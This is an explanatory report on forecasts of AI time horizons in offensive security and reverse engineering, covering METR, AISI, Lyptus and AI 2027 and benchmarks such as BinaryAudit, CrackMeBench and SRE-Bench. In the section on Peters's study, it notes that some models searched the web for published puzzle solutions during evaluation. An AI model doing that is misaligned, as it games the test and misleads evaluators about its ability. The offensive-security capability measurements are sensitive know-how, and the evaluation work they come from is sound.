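The surveys of AI researchers collected opinions about tasks, most of which nobody had measured. In 2025 forecasters began to extrapolate from test results instead. They compared different tasks by how long each takes a skilled person, and tracked how long a task the best models could complete. Researchers soon applied this measure to security tasks, including some reverse engineering, so these forecasts were more relevant to compiled code than the surveys had been. Most of the forecasts that could be checked by May 2026 had predicted slower progress than occurred.

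### Measuring a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, from questions that take a second to projects that take 30 hours, and timed skilled people on most of them, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks they had to use researchers' estimates.

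They then ran each model about eight times on every task, as an agent with tools, and an automatic checker marked the results. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of task length counts as an equal step in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

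The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

t = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Extending the curve gives about 9 minutes at 90% and 35 seconds at 99%. The last two figures are only illustrations, since METR had too few tasks to measure very high success rates, but they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of task a model can complete reliably.

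A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

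The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. If the horizon doubles every d months, then m months from now it will be

h × 2^(m/d)

and it will reach a target H after d × log₂(H/h) months. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Their fitted doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. They extrapolated that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

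If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the horizons are wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time is unaffected. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, which depends heavily on who does the timed work. When METR tested its method on some of its own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon measured against contractors could therefore be 3 to 12 minutes measured against maintainers.

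The assumption that each doubling is an equal step is also doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that the same number of doublings can represent quite different amounts of progress.

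### Peters's forecast for security work

In July 2025, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, with 362 tasks in total, tested short terminal commands that an expert could write in between one second and four minutes. The other three consisted of capture-the-flag puzzles in reverse engineering, cryptography, web attacks and other skills. One was for beginners, one came from university contests, and the third, Cybench, has 40 puzzles from international competitions. The hardest Cybench puzzle took the fastest team 25 hours.

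The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months since 2019. Peters wrote that at that pace it "could reach a full week in a little over five years".

The figures imply a somewhat earlier date than "a little over five years", which points to the second half of 2030. A 40-hour working week is 400 times six minutes, so reaching it takes 8.6 doublings, or about 43 months, which gives February 2029. Reaching a full week of 168 hours takes 10.7 doublings, or about 54 months, which gives January 2030. Peters may have used an unrounded doubling time, since one of about 5.7 months would give the later date for 168 hours. For a 40-hour week, the doubling time would have to be about seven months.

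Peters called the work a rough research note and listed its weaknesses. Peters, a software engineer and not a security specialist, estimated most of the human times with AI help. Only Cybench came with recorded times, and those were for the first team to solve each puzzle. Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times on a puzzle. These choices probably made the horizon too short. But many of the puzzles and their solutions had been public for years and were almost certainly in the models' training data, which would have made the horizon too long. Peters also caught models searching the web for published solutions and restricted their access.

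Around the same time, METR had measured a horizon ten times longer, about an hour, for software engineering. Peters suggested that the gap might arise because attacks are brittle and give little feedback, and also because elite contest teams work much faster than METR's contractors. When a commenter pressed the second point, Peters agreed that it could explain a significant part of the gap.

Results from a contest held that March suggest that the choice of humans was not the whole explanation. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov entered AI agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a competition with 8,129 registered human teams. They found a 50% horizon of about one hour of a median participant's time, again ten times longer than Peters's. The estimate stayed at a similar order of magnitude when they used the times of stronger teams. They measured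 time from when somebody first opened a puzzle until they submitted the answer, so the times would have included meals and sleep. The two studies also used different puzzles and agents, and it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

### The follow-up by Lyptus Research

In November 2025 Peters announced a follow-up study with Jack Payne. They planned to add two benchmarks based on flaws in real software, give each model several attempts at each task and pay a professional for time estimates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published the study in spring 2026. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* report its main results.

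| | Peters, July 2025 | Lyptus, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 5 | 7 |
| Human times | mostly Peters's estimates, with AI help | estimates calibrated by ten security professionals |
| Limit per task | 15 or 25 tool uses on puzzles | 2 million tokens |
| Best 50% horizons | about 6 minutes | 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex), 3.2 hours (Opus 4.6) |
| Doubling time since 2019 | about 5 months | 9.8 months |
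| Doubling time since 2024 | not given | 5.7 months |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a larger budget of them lengthened the horizon considerably.

At Peters's rate, the horizon should have grown from six minutes to about 21 minutes in the nine months to April 2026. Lyptus found a horizon nine times as long as that projection. Taken at face value, the two studies would imply that the horizon doubled five times in that period, or once every 1.8 months.

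Most of that jump probably came from the change in measurement. Projecting back nine months from Lyptus's 3.2 hours, using its 5.7-month doubling time, gives a horizon of about 64 minutes in July 2025, roughly eleven times what Petrov and Volkov had found. On this rough split, progress accounts for a threefold rise and the change in measurement for a factor of about eleven. The two best models were above Lyptus's trend line, so progress was probably more than threefold and the effect of measurement smaller.

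Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is close to Peters's five, but the two figures cover different periods. Peters's trend started with GPT-2 in 2019, and Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months over that longer period. The two studies evidently disagree about the oldest models. Extending Peters's trend back from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, whereas The Decoder puts Lyptus's starting point at 30 seconds. Peters's rate predicted the next nine months well, but partly by luck.

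The higher starting level affects the forecast more than the slightly slower growth rate does. Starting from 3.2 hours in April 2026 and doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon would reach 40 hours in about January 2028 and 168 hours around the end of that year. Both dates are about a year earlier than Peters's figures imply. The forecast of a full week in 2030 therefore looks too late, though on either trend a week-long horizon was still more than two years away.

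### The UK AI Security Institute's revised estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own set of security tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems and test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025.

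In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. At the earlier rate the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold.

The revised figure was also too slow. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. The suite had six tasks of eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

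The time horizon should have taken 23 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours at the faster of AISI's two rates, and 39 months at the slower. Within eight months, models were solving nearly all eight-hour tasks. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its day on these tasks. If so, the comparison overstates how much faster progress was than the two rates implied, but probably not by enough to make either rate fit the results.

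AISI could no longer say how long the horizon was. When a model solves almost every task in a test, there are too few failures to show where its success rate begins to fall, and the upper end of the estimate becomes very uncertain. Without the token limit, AISI couldn't calculate horizons at all. Six tasks are also a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. If those six happened to be unusually easy for AI, a larger set would have given shorter horizons. To check whether the earlier trend depended on any one model, AISI left out models one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

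AISI said its curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and that it couldn't tell whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. So it would be unfair to score its estimates as failed forecasts. But anyone who had used them as forecasts would have been wrong within months, in the same direction both times.

In a separate evaluation, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI cautioned that even these tasks test particular skills in isolation.

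METR was also running out of tasks. It had moved to a larger set in January 2026, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new set as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

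### A forecast of Cybench scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made a forecast that is easier to score, because it gave a percentage on a named benchmark. In February 2025 they predicted that the best Cybench score in January 2026 would be 55% for a simple agent and 66% for one with better tools and prompts.

Their method has two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of leading models over time. These ratings come from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

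rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × rating + b)))

They used a general rating because nearly every model had one, while few had Cybench scores. In tests on older data, this method was the second most accurate of six, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Some of those tests looked only about two months ahead, so they were weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

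By November 2025, two months before the forecast date, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was solving about 82% of a subset of Cybench on a single attempt, according to Anthropic figures that Peters cites. The higher forecast was 16 percentage points too low. The subset may have been easier or harder than the full benchmark, but only a much easier subset would explain the gap.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 90% for December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. A curve through 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December reaches 82% in about July. Opus 4.5 reached 82% roughly eight months before that, nine months after the forecast was made. Pimpale and colleagues had anticipated the likely cause, warning that models that spend more computation on reasoning before answering might progress faster. Most of their data came from models whose gains had depended on more training.

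### The AI 2027 coding forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times faster. The definition also requires that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers.

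One of their two models extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. It used a doubling time of 4.5 months rather than METR's seven because recent progress had been faster. Both forecasters' medians from this model were 2027. After they added other considerations, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters arrived at 2033. Lifland updated the horizon model a month later, following feedback, and its median moved to 2029.

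Much of the answer depended on two assumptions that the data could hardly test. Jurkovic's median for the horizon that a superhuman coder needs was six weeks of human work, and Lifland's was ten years. They also gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The doubling part of the model alone gives these dates:

| Horizon needed | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
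|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work (250 hours) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work (20,000 hours) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If doublings keep getting shorter in this way, they take at most 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, however many there are. The horizon then becomes infinite at the end of 2028, so the forecast date hardly depends on whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of weeks or decades. The full model also allowed for the cost and speed of AI and for AI speeding up its own development.

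The median dates fall after December 2026, so the main forecast can't be judged yet, but some of its inputs can be checked. The doubling time of 4.5 months was a good choice, since AISI calculated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon using METR's results from late 2024 onwards. It is harder to tell whether doubling times are getting shorter. Including Mythos Preview lowers the figure only to 4 months, which is weak evidence of acceleration, but METR's tasks were too short to measure a much larger jump.

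Forecasters have since relied less on task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast of automated coding, gives the most weight to uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work. It does so partly because it is easier to say how much uplift would amount to an automated coder than to say what time horizon would.

### Cotra's revision after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the end of the year. The longest 50% horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent progress had been faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

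Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast was much too conservative. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra put more weight on the individual results. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which are very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

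METR cannot confirm either forecast with these tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The original median looks too low, however. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, a task length of 12 hours in February would grow to 24 hours in June, half a year earlier than forecast, and to about 62 hours by December. Reaching 100 hours by then would require faster growth, so the revision both corrected the original forecast and predicted that progress would accelerate.

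Cotra also doubted that human time would remain a good measure of difficulty for long tasks. A month's work can usually be split among several people, unlike a one-hour debugging job. Agents that can handle the parts and keep good enough records might therefore complete the whole without a month-long time horizon.

### Why these horizons may not apply to reverse engineering

Peters and AISI each combined many security skills into one number, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose a test has equal numbers of web-security and reverse-engineering tasks at every length, and a model's 50% horizon is eight hours on the web tasks and 30 minutes on the reverse-engineering tasks, with a β of 0.86 for both. The combined horizon is two hours, which implies a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks. But at that length the model succeeds on 77% of the web tasks and only 23% of the reverse-engineering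 tasks.

Gaps of this size are plausible. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Results vary widely even within security. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that this OpenAI model solved all 22 medium and hard single-skill tasks, 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, and only 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite. The three sets differ in difficulty as well as in kind, so these results don't rank the model's skills, but an average over all 230 tasks would be a poor guide to its performance on any one set.

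AI agents could solve reverse-engineering puzzles by early 2025, but contest results don't show that they were better at these than at other security work. A week before Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov ran a contest of 20 puzzles, all in cryptography or reverse engineering. Four of the seven AI agents each solved 19, while the best agent in Cyber Apocalypse solved 20 of 62. These scores are hard to compare because the organisers of the smaller contest chose puzzles so that a basic agent would solve about half, and about two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse puzzles required contact with another machine, which some agents couldn't manage.

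Unlike most reverse engineering, puzzles also have a definite answer. A player who finds the secret string knows the work is done, while an analyst who has written an account of an unfamiliar program has no such confirmation. METR's tasks could all be scored automatically too, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

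Time horizons could be far longer on tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that, by the end of 2026, 50% horizons would reach years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but roughly hours or days at 90% reliability. Some reverse engineering is easy to check, such as recovering a function that must produce the same outputs as the original, but neither METR's tasks nor the security puzzles were designed to measure whether a patch leaves the rest of a program intact.

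Task length also depends on whose time is measured. An engineer who has worked on one manufacturer's devices for years may understand a new version in an hour, while an equally skilled newcomer needs a week. METR's contractors and maintainers differed similarly. If "expert level" means matching the specialist, a horizon based on newcomers' times will overstate how close AI is to it.

Some long jobs may also be easier than their length suggests. METR doesn't count searching a very large text for a few items as a long task, because many people or agents could divide the text between them. Searching thousands of functions for one faulty length check is similar. It might take one person weeks, but a group of agents might finish in an afternoon, with each doing only a short task. Working out how those functions depend on one another is harder to divide.

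The rate of progress may carry over to reverse engineering better than the time horizon itself. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons were very different. If reverse engineering improved as fast as other security work but started from a horizon ten times shorter, it would be 3.3 doublings behind, or about 17 months at five months per doubling. An error in the doubling time matters more when the horizon has further to grow. Going from six minutes to 168 hours takes about 50 months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time and 86 months at its earlier estimate of 8 months, a difference of about three years.

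## Early 2026: tests of AI agents on compiled code

The forecasts based on task length mixed reverse engineering with other security work. Between February and May 2026, researchers published four tests of AI on compiled code alone and one study of people reverse engineering with and without AI help. The best agent solved nearly all of one set of small puzzle programs within minutes. But in larger programs, the best agents missed half the planted backdoors, and most models reported backdoors that didn't exist.

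### BinaryAudit: backdoors in network software

A backdoor is hidden code that gives an outsider control of a program. Quesma, a software company in Warsaw, built a test called BinaryAudit with the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe adding backdoors by hand to four open-source network programs, including a web server, and compiling them without symbols. An agent with Ghidra and other free tools had to decide whether a binary contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it. In a few tasks, it had to identify which of three binaries had been altered.

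The binaries often had hundreds or thousands of functions, while a typical backdoor was about a dozen lines of code. Grabowski and colleagues thought a skilled reverse engineer could spot the backdoors fairly easily, but they didn't have one try.

Claude Opus 4.6 led with 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. Across all models, 28% of runs on clean binaries produced a false alarm. Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, includes later models and shows two other models close to the top.

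| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean binaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, extra-high effort | 46% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate for Opus 4.6 is an average over the eight clean binaries listed in Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* (2026). Each model had about three runs per task, so each model's rate is based on about 24 runs. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 12% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 24 runs.

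Grabowski and colleagues say a practical detector needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because most software is clean. If one program in 10,000 has a backdoor, an analyst who scanned 10,000 programs with Opus 4.6 would get about 2,500 false alarms and have an even chance of finding the one real backdoor.

Opus 4.6 was also erratic, which its 49% average doesn't show. Of the 19 detection tasks, it solved four (21%) on every run, nine on some runs and six on none, so it solved 68% at least once. One of the six failures cost nothing and lasted under a minute, so it was probably a technical fault. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* (2026) reports the same average for Gemini 3.1 Pro but different strengths. Gemini solved six tasks on every run and seven on none. Between them, the two models solved 16 of the 19 tasks at least once, but an analyst who ran both would still have to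 work out which reports to believe.

Grabowski and colleagues describe a success and a failure in detail. In the web server, Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor that ran commands hidden in a web request. A search for suspicious text turned up nothing, so the model listed the outside functions that each component used and found one that runs commands. It then located the function that called this one, read the decompiled code and confirmed that the program used it. The function still had a revealing name, which made the task easier than it would have been with a fully stripped binary.

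The failure involved a program that assigns network addresses. Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but decided that this was the program's normal way of running scripts. It never traced the command to its source, a packet sent over the network. The experts that Votipka and colleagues watched tested their hypotheses, but Opus 4.6 accepted a reasonable one without testing it.

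The results also depended heavily on settings. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors at its default setting and 46% at extra-high effort. A low score at one setting is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do. However, the newer GPT-5.4 found only 18% even at extra-high effort.

BinaryAudit's main weakness is that its 19 detection tasks come from just four programs, with no human results for comparison. Agents might also have done better with better tools. Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in Go because Ghidra took 40 minutes to load one and then returned incorrect data, while the commercial tool IDA Pro loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code.

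### CrackMeBench: small puzzles in five minutes

A crackme is a small program written as a reverse-engineering exercise. It typically asks for a password, and the player has to work out what it will accept. David and Gervais (2026) generated 12 crackmes for *CrackMeBench*, each with 17 to 54 lines of source code, and added eight that were already public. Agents had standard analysis tools, no internet access and five minutes per puzzle. Some puzzles required a script that produced a valid serial number for any username, and David and Gervais tested the script on usernames the agent hadn't seen.

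| Puzzles solved | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier generated puzzles | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Six harder generated puzzles | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Eight public puzzles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 took under two minutes per generated puzzle on average, at a cost of about 86 cents. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, and 11 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate from 62% to nearly 100%. The version of Kimi K2 tested was from July 2025, so its age may partly explain its weaker results.

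The pass@3 scores here allow up to three submissions within one run, not three separate attempts. The extra submissions made no difference, because in 29 of the 60 runs the agent's first submission was correct, and in the other 31 it ran out of time without submitting anything. Agents could test a password on the program before submitting it, whereas in BinaryAudit they had no way to confirm that a suspicious function was really a backdoor.

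Every failure was a time-out, so the test's main weakness is its five-minute limit. David and Gervais say they didn't intend the runs to resemble an expert's session on the hardest public puzzles. In some failed runs, the agent had already found the password check but kept exploring. The low scores on public puzzles may therefore reflect slowness more than inability.

Three of the generated puzzles hint at how program size affects agents. All three required serial numbers and had similar amounts of source code, but they were written in different languages. Rust and Go compilers add a lot of supporting code to a binary.

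| Language | Lines of source | Size of binary | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 33 | 14 KB | solved in 74 seconds |
| Go | 37 | 1,245 KB | solved in 249 seconds |
| Rust | 28 | 383 KB | out of time |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 solved the C puzzle but neither of the others. The serial-number rules may have differed in difficulty, but the pattern suggests that irrelevant code slows an agent down even when the relevant part is short. An expert, by contrast, can skip a language's standard code after recognising it.

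Agents in CrackMeBench could alter copies of a program while analysing it, but a patched program did not count as an answer, so the benchmark didn't test binary patching.

### Recovering names and reading disguised code

Two tests from April 2026 produced much worse results, mostly with older models that had no tools. Won, Ma and Jin (2026), in *REBENCH*, asked models to restore the names and types that compilation had removed. They split each function name into words and compared these with the words in the original name. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the original words that the model recovered. The score combines them:

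F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best F1 score for recovering function names from decompiled code was 0.38 on 32-bit x86 programs and 0.16 on 64-bit ones. No model scored above 0.06 on types, which had to match exactly.

These scores are weak evidence of what the best AI of 2026 can do. Won and colleagues tested only seven models, released between 2023 and 2025, with 13 to 15 billion parameters each. They excluded larger commercial models and limited the input to 1,024 tokens, which rules out long functions and most of the surrounding program.

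A low score for names doesn't prove that the AI misunderstood the code, as was also true in BinMetric, the earlier test by Shang and colleagues. Won and colleagues gave credit for synonyms, but they cite a finding that two developers choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduced BinDeObfBench, which tests whether models can simplify obfuscated code. Obfuscation makes a program harder to read without changing what it does, for instance by adding branches that don't affect the result. The researchers applied six kinds of obfuscation, alone and in combination, and gave models such as GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 the decompiled code of single functions. They then used an automatic score to measure how closely each model's version resembled the original in meaning, but didn't run the code.

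The similarity score is the test's main weakness. Code obfuscated with misleading branches scored 71% before any model changed it. GPT-4o's version scored 68%, lower than the unchanged code. DeepSeek-R1's version scored 69%, but it cut a standard estimate of reading effort by 63%. An analyst might well prefer that version if it still did the same thing, though the score can't show whether it did.

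CrackMeBench suggests that current agents can handle at least some protections. GPT-5.5 took between 91 and 134 seconds each to solve a puzzle with misleading branches, one that decrypted its checks only while running, and one that tried to detect a debugger. The programs were tiny, but GPT-5.5 could run them and test its ideas, while the models in BinDeObfBench had to work from the text alone.

### Experts and novices with AI help

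None of these four tests compared AI with people. The closest study to a direct comparison was *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. Basque and colleagues measured how AI help changed the work of 24 experts, who reported an average of six years of experience, and 24 novices, who reported an average of two.

Each participant studied two programs of 427 and 461 lines, with 26 functions each. One was a server with its own communication protocol and the other was an encrypted file manager. Participants had AI help with one of the two, chosen at random. They read the code in IDA Pro but could not run it or use a debugger. They had to explain in writing how someone could obtain a secret stored by the program, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

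The AI help came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could ask for function summaries, better names, likely flaws and a few other things, or chat freely. They did so 1,517 times.

Without AI, experts scored an average of 4.79 and novices 3.12, so even experts only partly understood these small programs after more than an hour of reading. Basque and colleagues also calculated an understanding rate by dividing each score by the minutes taken. With AI help, the novices' rate rose by 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and was no longer significantly different from the experts' rate. The experts' rate didn't change significantly.

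The 98% figure is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper Basque and colleagues give the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. With only 24 people in each group, the study could also miss a moderate difference between novices with AI and experts.

The experts' flat average concealed gains on code that resembled the AI's training data and losses on other code. With AI, they worked more than twice as fast on four functions containing well-known algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two functions with custom logic. The models' suggested names show a similar pattern. For functions that implemented known algorithms, 85% of the models' names were right, compared with 66% of people's. For other functions, the figures were 57% for models and 65% for people, which was not a significant difference.

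False reports of flaws did the most harm. The AI's suggestions led three participants to describe a flaw that didn't exist, and they spent more than twice the average time on the functions involved. Participants who more often asked the AI to look for flaws tended to understand the program less well, although they may have asked because they were already stuck.

EURECOM, one of the three institutions behind the study, wrote in a summary that AI led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support this claim. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, but 10 of those came from people working without AI. EURECOM also compares the experts' results with a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. In both cases, time spent checking and correcting the AI offset the time it saved.

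The study's main weakness as evidence for a forecast is that its models were already old when it appeared and mostly answered questions about one function at a time. Unlike the agents in BinaryAudit and CrackMeBench, they couldn't explore a program by themselves. The study also never tested AI working alone, so it shows how much a 2024 assistant helped an expert but not how close AI was to replacing one.

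### How the same months supported opposite forecasts

Someone who expected rapid progress could point out that GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 puzzles, and that agents often worked under artificial limits, such as five minutes per puzzle or a low effort setting. Grabowski and colleagues noted that models could not reliably operate Ghidra a year earlier, and predicted that scores would improve drastically now that agents could solve some of the tasks. A sceptic could reply that the best agents missed half of the backdoors in BinaryAudit, although its creators considered them easy, and that Opus 4.6 explained one away despite knowing how to use the tools.

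Differences in program size can explain much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. Suppose an agent reads every function in a program and wrongly flags one in 3,500. It would raise a false alarm on less than 1% of programs with 26 functions, like those in the human study, but on about 25% of programs with 1,000 functions. This is only an illustration, because real agents read selectively and their mistakes aren't independent. But it shows how an agent could look almost perfect on small programs and unreliable on large ones, even if it read individual functions equally well in both. To get its false-alarm rate below 0.001% on the larger programs, the agent would have to wrongly flag fewer than one function in 100 million, unless it could check its suspicions in some other way.

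The trend in BinaryAudit scores was also inconclusive. The best score rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about October 2027. If the line instead starts in November 2025, when the best model scored 44%, it reaches 100% almost a year after that date in 2027. The difference between 44% and 49% is only about three successful runs, and scores rarely rise in a straight line, so neither projected date deserves much confidence.

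Together, CrackMeBench and BinaryAudit suggested that agents were already useful on small programs when they could test their own answers, that more time would probably raise their scores, and that nobody should yet rely on an agent to declare a large program safe. The two tests differed in too many ways to show how long the weakness on large programs would last. CrackMeBench had smaller programs, newer models and a way for agents to confirm their answers, and any of these could have produced its higher scores. To separate these explanations, researchers needed large programs with answers that an agent could check. When Spence and colleagues later introduced SRE-Bench, they criticised existing tests for relying on small programs.

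## August to October 2026: SRE-Bench and its near-complete solution

In August 2026, a group led from Columbia University introduced SRE-Bench, which combines large programs with automatic grading of every answer. The best model fully solved 31.5% of the binaries, and Columbia DAPLab described the task as "far from solved" on a project page.

Scores rose far above 31.5% within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, reports that the new model scored 88.0% on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), scored 82.1% and 98.1%. Part of the rise is due to different test conditions, since the higher scores come from internal tests without safeguards or budget limits, while the 31.5% comes from a more restricted test of models as customers get them.

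### Five designs, 262 binaries

Spence and colleagues had reverse engineers with an average of six years' experience write 19 private programs, and the whole benchmark took more than 5,000 hours of expert work. The programs average about 16,900 lines of source code, compared with 36 for the puzzles that David and Gervais generated. The team wrote each of five designs separately in C, C++, Rust and Go, except the firmware, which has no Go version.

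| Design | What the program is | What the agent has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | a client for an encrypted, private protocol | a client that takes a live server through every stage of the protocol |
| Game | a text-based dungeon game with 20 floors | sequences of moves that trigger six hidden behaviours |
| File format | a compressor with no matching decompressor | a decompressor that restores six archives exactly |
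| Malware | a harmless imitation of malware | a clean-up tool that removes six kinds of effect and spares other data |
| Firmware | the software of an invented microcontroller | commands that gain progressively fuller control of the device |

In every case the agent has to build something that works, so a plausible but wrong explanation earns nothing.

SRE-Bench has 262 binaries with six tasks each, for a total of 1,572 tasks. A binary counts as solved only if the agent completes all six. Spence and colleagues compiled eight ordinary versions of each of the 16 non-firmware programs, which differ in whether the compiler optimised the code, whether symbols remain, and whether the file contains its own copy of the libraries it uses. They then made eight more versions of each program with different combinations of protections. The remaining binaries are two versions of each firmware program.

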